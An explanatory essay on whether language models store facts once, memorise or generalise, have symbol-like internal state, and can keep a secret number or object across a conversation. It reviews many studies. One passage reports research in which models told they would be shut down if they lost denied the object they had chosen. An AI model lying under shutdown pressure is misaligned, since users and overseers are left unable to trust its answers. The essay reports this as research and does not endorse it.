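# Do language models rely on a fixed internal representation, and are their answers memorised or generalised?

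## What would it mean for a language model to have a fixed internal representation?

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to follow a given text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their answers by doing this repeatedly. Because these programs answer factual questions, researchers have often compared them to databases. A database stores each fact once, as a record, and returns that record however the question is asked.

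Whether a language model has a fixed internal representation is hard to answer, partly because the term can mean several things. A second dispute is whether a model's correct answers repeat text from training or come from something the model can apply to new cases. Both disputes depend on how the model works.

### From a question to an answer

When a language model is given the question "What is the capital of France?", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers called an embedding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare the embedding to a basic definition that ignores context. At this stage, "bank" has the same embedding in a text about fishing as in a text about loans.

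The lists then pass through a stack of layers, in a design called the transformer. Attention layers bring information from earlier tokens into the current one, so that "water" and "mud" nearby shift "bank" towards its riverside sense. These alternate with multi-layer perceptrons, which process each token's list separately. The temporary numbers that the model computes along the way are called activations. The weights, another set of numbers, determine how each layer changes the activations. Training adjusts the weights, over an enormous quantity of text, to reduce the model's errors in predicting the next token. The weights then stay fixed, and are the same for every user and conversation, until the developer trains the model again.

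At the top of the stack, the model turns the activations of the last token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(Paris) = exp(score of Paris) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The program draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and appends it to the text. It then repeats the procedure on the longer text. Developers can make the draw less random, or have the program always take the most probable token.

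### What lasts and what does not

Only the weights and the text carry over from one step to the next. A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next token. In a chat, this includes the earlier messages from both sides, and without them the model has no record of the conversation. *Position* (2025), a paper on how language-model agents differ from ordinary software agents, calls the models stateless for this reason.

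Activations are harder to classify. The program could recompute all of them at every step, but in practice it saves some. For each token, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value. The layer's output for the current token is a blend of the values of all tokens so far, weighted by how well the current query matches each key. This calculation uses only the current token's query, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out, so the program can store the earlier keys and values in a key-value cache and reuse them. Reuse is safe because a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text doesn't change them.

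*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this cache as an internal state. I think that is compatible with statelessness, although the two sound like opposites.

The cache is a working state, but the weights and the text fully determine it. Deleting it and running the same text through the model again produces the same numbers, apart from rounding differences. Experiments are needed to show whether the cache can still hold a value that the text never mentions. Unlike recomputing the cache, sampling a token again could give a different result, so the written token is the only sure record of the choice.

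### A lookup and a distribution

Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A database that contains this triple returns "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France. If the triple is missing, it returns nothing.

The sampling procedure has no equivalent of the empty result. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* that softmax gives every candidate token a positive probability. If "Paris" scores seven points more than "Lyon" after the prompt "The capital of France is", it is about 1,100 times as probable, since exp(7) is roughly 1,100, but "Lyon" still has some chance. A model can write "I don't know", but those words have to compete for probability with all the others.

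In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Answers can vary like this even if the model is stable inside. The weights were the same each time, and the probabilities may have been too. If a model's probability is spread thinly over many dates, it can print a different date on every attempt.

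Comparing different questions about the same fact is more informative. "The capital of France is" and "What is the capital of France?" are different contexts, and the model computes a separate distribution for each. The arithmetic does not guarantee that the two will agree. If they do, training produced the agreement, and it could have done so in more than one way.

### Three separate claims

One claim is about storage: the model holds a fact once, and every way of asking draws on that copy. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, call this property task-invariance, and take from database design the idea of a "single source of truth". They put the same triples to models in six formats:

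- continuing a sentence;
- filling in a blank;
- answering an open question;
- choosing the right option from a list;
- choosing the wrong option;
- judging whether a statement is true.

A model could answer correctly in all six formats using either a single representation of the fact or six separate copies. To tell which, we have to find out which weights it uses for each format. The difference matters when correcting or deleting a fact, because changing one copy could leave the others intact.

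Another claim is that a signal in a model's activations means the same thing in every context. The activations at one layer form a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with very many dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input is a picture or a description in one of several languages. The weights determine how the model responds to an input, and the activations show the response. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) test the claim on a signal for truth in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, to separate true answers from false ones, and then check whether it still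 does so in the middle of a conversation. A safety monitor that relies on a truth signal works only if the signal keeps its meaning.

The remaining claim is about short-term memory. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines latent state persistence as the ability to create an internal variable and keep it over several turns without writing it down. In its simplest case, a guessing game, the user tells the model to think of a number and keep it secret. A person who plays fairly has a particular number in mind from then on, but the conversation with the model contains only the statement that it has chosen one.

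These claims are logically independent. A language model might store the capital of France once and use it in every format, yet play the guessing game without having picked a number. It might also store the fact once while its signal for "true" reverses halfway through a role-play. Conversely, a ten-line program can pick a secret number and answer every question about it correctly while containing no facts about the world. Failure at the guessing game is therefore no evidence about how a model stores geographical facts.

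### Memorisation and generalisation

The word "memorised" also has more than one meaning. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main senses. Verbatim memorisation is the exact reproduction of a passage from the training text. A typical test supplies the beginning of a passage and checks whether the model produces the rest, although *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists several competing formal definitions. Factual memorisation means retaining the content of a passage, but not necessarily its wording. The paper's example is a model that has been trained on an encyclopaedia-style article about cats' eyes and can then answer "Why can cats see so well in the dark?"

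A model generalises when it answers correctly in a wording, task, language or case that its training did not cover. Generalisation can overlap with memorisation. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) observe that "Paris is the capital of France" is memorised, because it is a specific piece of information, and also general, because the model's knowledge of it does not depend on one sentence. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, roughly defines memorisation as learning that involves only little generalisation, and acknowledges that there is no clear boundary between the two.

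Models can answer some questions only from memory. *ECLEKTIC* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. A model cannot work out that the answer is Tobias Meister by reasoning about Pitt, Germany or cinema. Birthdays also have to be memorised. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect a model that has had only its initial training to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

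Xu and colleagues quantify how much information this kind of knowledge requires. They consider a world in which true claims are a tiny, random selection of the plausible ones, so there is no pattern to learn. Suppose a model's confidence scores carry at most R nats of information per fact about which claims are true (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the model accepts every true claim, it must also accept at least a fraction e^(−R) of the false ones. With three nats per fact, that is about 5%, or around 18 of the 364 wrong dates for a birthday. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors, but the model would then reject some true claims. This is a limiting case, and real knowledge has more structure, but a model cannot use rules learned elsewhere to work out an arbitrary fact it has failed to retain.

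When a model has memorised who dubs Brad Pitt, it is more useful to ask whether its access to that fact generalises to new phrasings than to criticise it for memorising.

A language model can either recall a sum or compute it. Anthropic's researchers, writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread in March 2025, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it does both. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total. Another used what amounts to a memorised table for single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a final 5. Together they produced 95. The model had generalised its use of this memorised entry to quite different texts, including an academic citation where it had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

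Merullo and colleagues also got mixed results when they edited the weights of OLMo-2 7B, a small open model. They removed components that matter little on average across a broad sample of text, expecting widely shared mechanisms to survive. The edited model could reproduce only 3–16% of the passages it had previously recited. It kept 95–106% of its original score on logical reasoning, 74–86% on factual questions answered without a source, and 66–74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, it wrote out the same correct steps as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The researchers leave open whether the original model had memorised its sums or computed them with specialised mechanisms that the edit broke.

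### A ladder of generalisation

Whether a model has memorised or generalised an answer is usually a matter of degree, so it helps to ask how much a question can differ from the training text before the model gets it wrong. For example, a model might have read the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and nothing else on the subject.

| What the test changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same wording) | "The capital of France is …" |
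| Wording | "Which city is France's capital?" |
| Task | "True or false: Lyon is the capital of France." |
| Language | "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Frankreich?" |
| Inference | "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" |

This fact would be a poor test of a real model. The model's training text will have included versions of most of these questions in many languages, so the model could answer the German one correctly without transferring anything from English. Experimenters therefore look for facts whose presence in the training text they can control or at least estimate.

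*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserts invented facts into the training text and tests the model on them in both the original sentence and a paraphrase with the same ending. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a smaller change, varying the name used for a person or thing while keeping the triple fixed. To test across languages, Goldman and colleagues chose facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages, which makes it less likely that a model learned the same fact separately in more than one language.

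New inference covers the widest range of tasks. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) distinguishes applying a fact, combining it with others and reasoning about a counterfactual, and tests each separately from recall and paraphrase. Failures of new inference are also the hardest to interpret. A model that gets the Eiffel Tower question wrong may be unable to use what it has stored about Paris, or it may have stored the wrong country for the tower, so a fair test must first check each fact separately.

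## Why do some argue that language models have no symbolic state?

A conventional program could answer the Eiffel Tower question in two steps. It would look up the tower's country in a database and store the result in a variable, then look up the capital of the country in that variable. The database entries and the variable are both symbolic state, meaning explicit records that later steps can look up and reuse. Engineers do not build such records into a transformer, which has only weights and activations, so some critics conclude that language models have no symbolic state. The oldest version of this argument predates language models and was about people.

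### The argument from systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), criticised psychologists who modelled the mind as a neural network, a web of simple units with weighted connections. Language models descend from these networks. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
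2. Reusable symbols explain why. If both thoughts combine the same symbols for John, the girl and loving, a mind that can put together one can put together the other.
3. The design of a neural network offers no such explanation. A network can have a unit that stands for "John loves the girl" without having one for "the girl loves John".
4. The mind therefore works by combining symbols, and a neural network can at most describe the machinery that carries this out.

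Fodor and Pylyshyn compare an unsystematic mind to someone who has learned English from an enormous phrase book. This person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers don't have gaps like that. Their reasoning is systematic too, but a network could infer P from "P and Q and R" and not from "P and Q", or simplify only the premises it acquired on certain days, and nothing in its design would make such gaps surprising.

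Fodor and Pylyshyn reject the reply that we could build only networks that have both units, because this stipulates systematicity when the theory needs a mechanism that enforces it. They also allow that a network might implement a symbol system. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) therefore presents their challenge as a dilemma in which networks either cannot match human behaviour or match it by implementing classical symbols.

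This argument does not show that language models lack symbols. Its third premise is about what the design guarantees, and training might produce structure the design does not require. If a language model were thoroughly systematic, Fodor and Pylyshyn's own reasoning would be a reason to look for symbols inside it.

The argument also has little bearing on isolated facts. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that the phrase book is a good model of learning vocabulary, since someone can learn the word "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer". Likewise, a language model could be perfectly systematic in how it combines what it has stored and still not have stored many people's birthdays.

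### Symbols made of numbers

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied that a list of numbers can have parts, even if no single number in the list stands for one of them. The simplest way to represent a sentence in a network is to add together the lists for its words. But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, combines each word (the filler) with its position (the role) before adding. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper that Smolensky co-wrote, use this version:

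E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is the list of numbers for a filler and each r is the list for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a grid. W and b then stretch, rotate and shift the sum of the grids into a single list, E.

As a small example that leaves out the verb, W and b, let "cats" be (2, 1), "dogs" be (0, 3), the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). For "cats chase dogs", the first column of the grid is "cats" (2, 1) and the second is "dogs" (0, 3). For "dogs chase cats", the columns swap. In a real network, W scrambles this layout, but a simple calculation can still recover which word fills which role if the lists for the roles are different enough.

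Fodor was still not persuaded in 1997, and explained why in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*. One objection, which he and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin had made in 1990, was that the parts of a representation must be present to have effects. When somebody reads "John loves the girl", the word "John" is on the page and affects the reader. In Smolensky's scheme, only the total is present. A mathematician can calculate the parts from the total, but that does not mean the network uses them.

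This dispute was largely philosophical in 1990. Researchers can now test it by changing one part of a model's activations and seeing whether its answer changes accordingly.

### Symbol-like mechanisms in trained models

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama3-70B, an open model from 2024, could complete a simple pattern. Each prompt contained two examples of the pattern ABA or ABB and an unfinished third. For instance, after "cup river cup" and "sky lamp sky", the model should complete "door moon" with "door". The researchers chose the words at random, so associations between particular words could not help. The model was right 95% of the time.

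Attention layers contain many separate units called heads, and the researchers found three kinds that did the work in sequence:

- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark the words in the examples as A or B.
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads work out whether an A or a B should come next.
- In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that currently fills that place.

The last step resembles a program looking up the value of a variable. To check that the model relies on these heads, the researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word ended an example, but as an A in one and as a B in the other. Copying the relevant heads' output between the two runs pushed the model towards the answer that fitted the other prompt's pattern. In a separate test, they switched off the most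 influential heads, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off the least influential heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost every head was off.

Yang and colleagues add that the variables are not perfectly abstract, because the first two kinds of head also keep some information about the particular words. They suggest this could be why the content of a problem affects how well language models reason about its form.

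McCoy and colleagues tested Smolensky's formula on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, using tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. For each problem, they replaced the activations in every layer with numbers calculated from the formula. The model's accuracy hardly changed; the largest average gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

They then edited individual parts. After the model read −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the formula's contribution for "3" in its position and added the one for "8". The model then answered −34 instead of −14. In a sentence about economists who stopped some polite tourists, they changed the role of "polite", and the model continued as if the economists had been the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, the expected change occurred 90.3% of the time on average.

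This is strong evidence against the objection about causes, at least for these tasks, but the researchers had to guess which roles to look for and used problems with a fixed format. Both studies show that a model can attach a value to a variable when the current prompt supplies the value, which is different from storing a fact once in the weights. They also don't address the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's argument from the game of Twenty Questions, where the text never states what the model is supposed to have in mind.

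### Where the mechanisms come from

Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a mechanism that enforces systematicity. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) propose that varied training data leads to such a mechanism. They trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. To measure how far a network relied on abstract roles, they swapped its internal signals for A and B and recorded the flip rate, which is how often its answer switched to the one the other pattern required.

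In one experiment, the researchers varied how many words had a fixed role during training. When any word could be an A or a B, the flip rate was 98%. When every word had a fixed role, the flip rate fell to nearly zero, although the networks still solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly. These networks had learned a shortcut based on which words usually play which role. With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks trained this way failed when the researchers reversed the roles.

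Learning more rules also helped. Again with 100 words, the flip rate was 5% for networks that learned two rules and 95% for those that learned ten. The transformer design was not necessary, since a plain network without attention reached 100% in all five training runs. However, the trained transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages in Llama3-70B, and Li and Webb do not know whether large models develop in the same way.

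These results support part of the 1988 argument. The same design produced networks with and without symbol-like mechanisms, so the design does not guarantee systematicity. But the networks that became systematic did so because their training data made shortcuts unreliable and a general rule worked better.

Sceptics think that training still falls short. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, re-examined a well-known network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained to combine rules by practising on many small tasks. They found that it struggled with rules even slightly different from those in its training. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) likewise concludes that neural networks do not yet match human systematicity. In an older experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the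 subject often made mistakes when it was the object.

McCoy and colleagues suggest how this can happen in a network with structured representations. Training may have organised only the combinations that the network encountered, so it may have no sensible representation for a new one.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that people are not perfectly systematic either, and that large language models have narrowed the gap with them. They also argue that neural networks now show the kinds of behaviour psychologists once took as proof of symbols, so behaviour can no longer settle whether a system uses them. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) emphasises that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about how the mind represents things rather than behaviour.

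Better evidence would come from testing models on words that appeared in only one role in their training data. If models regularly failed when such a word appeared in another role, Fodor and Pylyshyn's doubts would look justified. If a model handled the new role correctly, and edits like McCoy's worked on the new combination in ordinary text as well as in fixed templates, it would be hard to deny that the model had reusable symbols.

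### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) make a different argument, about meaning, in *Climbing towards NLU*. They use "language model" for a system that learns only by predicting text, and define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate by it. Text contains only the language, not the speaker's intentions or the things the language is about, so they conclude that a system that learns from text alone cannot learn meaning.

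Their thought experiment involves two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it notices which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and takes B's place. At first, A doesn't notice. When A describes a home-made coconut catapult, the octopus can send back a generic compliment. Then A writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon with only some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help.

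One reply is that a word's meaning depends at least partly on how it relates to other words and how people use it. Someone who has never seen a chess set can still know what a bishop is, because the rules determine what a bishop does. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a model can capture important aspects of meaning through the relations between its internal states. Relations in text can also mirror relations in the world. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the way text-only models arrange colour words partly matches the way people perceive colours.

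This reply works better for "bishop" than for "bear". A network of relations alone does not determine which things in the world it is about, and A needs advice about a real bear. Bender and Koller's conclusion is therefore more plausible as a claim about reference than as a claim about all kinds of meaning.

Even if they are right, it does not follow that a model has no symbolic state. A database can store the triple (France, capital, Paris) for decades and return it reliably without understanding what France is. The octopus could likewise keep a card index of everything it has overheard without understanding any of it. Whether a model *believes* what it represents is a separate question.

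The argument also applies less directly to today's chat assistants than to the models of 2020, because developers now train assistants on more than text prediction. Griffiths and colleagues mention training to follow instructions and the use of software that checks a model's reasoning. A good answer about bears from such a system doesn't refute Bender and Koller, and neither would one from a text-only model, since people have written a great deal about bears.

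A fairer test would show a text-only model a few colours with their names and then ask it to name others. If it could, much of its ability to connect words to the world would come from the structure it had learned from text. If it needed a separate example for every colour, that would support Bender and Koller's argument.

### The knowledge-base analogy

Fabio Petroni and colleagues explicitly compared language models to databases in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They gave BERT, a 2018 language model, sentences with a missing word, such as one about Dante's birthplace, and found that it could fill in many facts without further training. They saw practical advantages over a conventional knowledge base, since nobody has to decide in advance which relations to record and the model learns from ordinary text without human labelling.

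Critics object that this omits what makes a knowledge base useful, which is that once an administrator corrects a record, every query that uses it returns the new value. But a language model may give one answer to a question and another to its paraphrase, and an edit to its weights may correct the first answer but not the second, or make the model wrong about an unrelated fact. I think this is a decisive reason not to use a language model in place of a knowledge base.

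Some people go further and take inconsistent answers as evidence that the model has no stored fact at all. But ordinary databases can be inconsistent too. If a company keeps a customer's address in both its billing and delivery systems and updates only one, the two addresses will differ. The inconsistency arises because the address is stored twice, with no single source of truth.

Inconsistent answers from a language model could have the same cause. The model could also have a single record that some questions fail to retrieve, or have no record and guess from the wording each time. The answers alone are not enough to tell these cases apart.

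McCoy and colleagues give an example of errors arising despite an orderly internal code. They trained a second network to reconstruct whole sentences from GPT-OSS's activations at the final full stop, and it got 71% of complex sentences exactly right. When they gave it approximations of those activations calculated from Smolensky's formula, it got 96% right, although it had trained only on the originals. The researchers infer that the original activations follow the formula approximately, with enough noise to cause mistakes. The experiment shows that a 29% error rate is compatible with a systematic code, though it does not prove that all the missing words were recoverable from the original activations, because the approximations were calculated using the words of each sentence.

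Consistent answers are not conclusive either. Li and Webb's networks answered almost perfectly when every word had a fixed role, but they did so without the abstract mechanism the task seemed to require.

Researchers have to intervene to tell the explanations apart. Suppose a model answers a question about a capital correctly in one wording but not in another. Retrieval is the likely problem if a hint makes the second wording work, or if a probe can read the right answer from the activations while the model is giving the wrong one. If the model answers both wordings correctly, researchers can edit the weights behind one answer and check whether the other also changes, as it should if the two answers rely on a shared record rather than separate copies. The case for an absent record is strongest when no wording, hint or probe recovers the fact better than it would for a model that had never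 encountered it.

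## Can a model keep something in mind that it has not written down?

The symbol-like mechanisms in Llama3-70B and GPT-OSS-20b worked with values that researchers had put in the prompt. In the game Twenty Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. A chatbot that plays the first role has to keep to an object that, unlike the values in those prompts, the conversation never mentions.

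In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot playing twenty questions has no object in mind when it says it has thought of one. In their view, the model makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, so several objects can remain possible until the end. To check this, they suggest that the user give up, ask what the object was, and then have the program generate that last reply again. Sometimes the new reply will name a different object that fits the same answers, whereas someone who had been thinking of a piano throughout would say "piano" both times. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which proposes the game as a classroom exercise, likens this to a version described by the physicist John Wheeler, in which the object takes shape through the questions.

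The check is conclusive only when the two replies differ. If the model names the same object twice, it may have chosen that object at the start, or it may tend to give that answer to that kind of request.

### Where a secret could be kept

In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) examined whether each place where a chat assistant holds information could store a secret number throughout a game.

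| Place | Can it keep a new secret between turns? |
|---|---|
| Weights | No. They are the same for every user and don't change during a conversation. |
| Visible conversation | Only if the model shows the secret to the user or writes it in code. |
| Key-value cache | Not a random one, because the text and the weights determine its contents. |
| Hidden reasoning | Yes, if the model writes the secret there and the provider keeps the reasoning. |
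| Long-term memory | Not well. It is for facts about the user, who can usually read it. |

The program makes a random choice only when it draws a token, and it adds that token to the text, so the cache cannot hold a random choice that the model has not written down. Kocakir and Ugurdag conclude that an unwritten decision "leaves no trace anywhere in the hardware".

That is true of random choices, but a model can also choose deterministically. Suppose a model always computes the number 7 from a particular opening request, and the activations at the request's last token represent it. At every later turn, attention layers could read the 7 from the cache, although nobody has written it. The cache argument therefore rules out only secrets that could have been different given the same text.

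### The sum test

Huang and colleagues devised a test that needs no access to a model's activations. The user asks the model to think of an integer from 1 to 10 without naming it, the model replies that it has one, and the user asks whether the number is, say, 4. Each conversation contains only one such question, and the researchers ran 200 conversations for each number.

Suppose the model picks its number, x, before the question arrives and answers honestly. It then says "yes" to 4 exactly when x is 4, and the same goes for the other numbers, so:

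P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(x = 1) + … + P(x = 10) = 1

The sum is 1 whether the model picks evenly or has a strong favourite. The researchers tested 17 models, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025:

| Sum | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4o (May and November 2024), GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Within 0.05 of 0 | o1-mini, o4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, QwQ-32B |
| 0.205 | o3-mini |
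| 0.465 | Llama 3.1 70B |
| 0.640 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 0.980 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| 1.085 | GPT-4o (August 2024) |
| 1.195 | Llama 3.1 405B |

Seven models never answered "yes" in 2,000 conversations. Huang and colleagues attribute this to "no" being the more likely continuation, because a guess at a number between 1 and 10 is usually wrong.

A model with a number in mind could score zero only by denying that number. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, found that models sometimes do this. They had three models play Twenty Questions and write the chosen object in a separate field of every reply. They then copied the conversation several times and asked about a different object in each copy. In an ordinary game, no model denied every object. When the instructions threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen3-235B denied all of them in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash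 in about 27%. The chosen object was in the text throughout, so the threat had changed only the answers. Huang and colleagues' prompt contained no threat, so their zeros are more likely to come from a missing number than from lying.

An honest player with a number in mind would have a sum of 1 for any range, but a sum of 1 doesn't prove that a player has a number in mind. A program that answers "yes" 10% of the time, whatever the question, would also score 1 for numbers up to 10. A good score on one range can therefore be misleading. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum close to 1 for numbers up to 10, but 2.18 for numbers up to 3, 2.025 for numbers up to 9 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20.

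GPT-4o also favoured 7, as people do when they pick a number. It answered "yes" to 7 in 60.5% of conversations, and in 89.5% when the researchers made its sampling much less random. At that setting it answered "yes" to 6 in 8.5% of conversations and almost never to anything else. A model that always derived 7 from the opening request would give nearly the same answers, but the sums for other ranges suggest that GPT-4o did not consistently follow any such rule.

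### Contradictions in longer games

Huang and colleagues also had models answer up to 250 questions in one conversation. The questions compared the model's unnamed object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A model contradicted itself if it said "yes" and later said that the object was lighter than a cat. The researchers checked each answer against their own rankings of 60 objects by volume, length, weight, density or hardness, and ran 200 games in each condition.

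| Model and help given | Mean questions before a contradiction | Games without a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 41.43 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 74.55 | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, given the rankings | 55.34 | 3% |
| GPT-4o, given the object | 68.33 | 21% |
| GPT-4o, given both | 87.81 | 27.5% |

The last row casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' inference that the main difficulty is keeping the same hidden object in mind. GPT-4o had the object's name at every question and the correct rankings to compare it with, but it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. If its errors were independent, roughly one contradictory answer in 200 would be enough to produce that rate. Much of the failure in this game may therefore come from ordinary mistakes, which a player with a stable object in mind would also make.

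Models do better in short games. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose a noun from a list of 80–100 and answer up to 20 questions about it. Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradictions in 95.5% of games and the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in 82.5%. This doesn't prove that either model had chosen a noun, because a model that reasons well enough can reread its earlier answers and avoid contradicting them without having a noun in mind.

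### Copying the conversation

A better test is to stop the game partway through and continue it in several copies. If the model has a secret, that secret should be the same in every copy. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to two games. In Hangman, the model chooses a word and the player guesses its letters. In the other, the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness, and a medical student asks about symptoms.

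After four turns, the researchers asked the model in one copy to reveal its secret. In each of the other copies, they asked whether the secret was one particular candidate. The five candidates were the revealed secret and four others that the researchers chose to fit the conversation so far. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed secret, rejected the other four and had not given the secret away earlier. The table shows the percentage of passes in 50 games per condition.

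| Game and condition | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, visible conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, earlier reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, private note | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, visible conversation only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, earlier reasoning kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, private note | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

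The Hangman results are stronger evidence than Huang and colleagues' long game that models have no secret in mind, because these models played well once they had a record of the word, so they clearly knew the rules. The diagnosis results are more mixed. A record helped Qwen3 32B very little, which may be because it tended to give the illness away in the conversation, and that counts as a failure.

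Without a record, the models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in Hangman, but in the diagnosis game it tended to reject every illness, including the one it had revealed in another copy of the game.

Baldelli and colleagues also tried Hangman on three commercial chatbots in November 2025. Gemini 3 displayed a summary of its hidden reasoning, so they could see the word change. In the first turn, the summary gave the word as "galaxy", and Gemini printed six blanks. When the user asked whether there was an A, the new summary gave the word as "jungle", and Gemini answered that there was no A.

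### A number that no longer exists

In most games, it is hard to tell exactly when the host (the player with the secret) has run out of possible secrets. Kocakir and Ugurdag chose Bulls and Cows, where a computer can list them all. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and scores each guess. A plus score counts digits in the right place, and a minus score counts digits that belong elsewhere in the number. If the number is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and 45987 scores −2.

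The first digit cannot be zero, so there are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 possible numbers. After each answer, the computer deletes every number that would have produced a different score, so it never deletes an honest host's number.

On 26 November 2026, the researchers played five games against ChatGPT Voice. A program chose each guess at random from the numbers that were still possible. In the fourth game, ChatGPT's first answer reduced the 27,216 possible numbers to 6,864. The next five answers left 810, 167, 20, 2 and finally only 73685, which the program then guessed. The only reply consistent with the earlier answers was +5, but ChatGPT gave +2, and after that no five-digit number fitted. When the program gave up and asked for the number, ChatGPT named 34785, which contradicted five of its seven answers.

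ChatGPT contradicted itself in all five games, between the fourth and seventh turns. Until then, its answers had narrowed the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's answers would have.

The researchers simulated hosts that had no number in mind to see how quickly they would contradict themselves. A host that ignored all its earlier answers had contradicted itself in 79% of games by the fifth turn and in every game by the seventh. A host that took its earlier answers into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games. In this simplified model, ChatGPT's results fit a host that takes its earlier answers into account on about 30% of turns, though with only five games the true figure could plausibly be as high as 60%.

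A host can also play perfectly without fixing a number in advance. At each turn, it picks any number that fits its earlier answers and scores the guess against that number. It never contradicts itself, and the simulated player needed 5.92 guesses on average to beat it, the same as for an honest host. Continuing several copies of the conversation would expose it, because it could settle on different numbers in different copies.

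### The impossibility theorem

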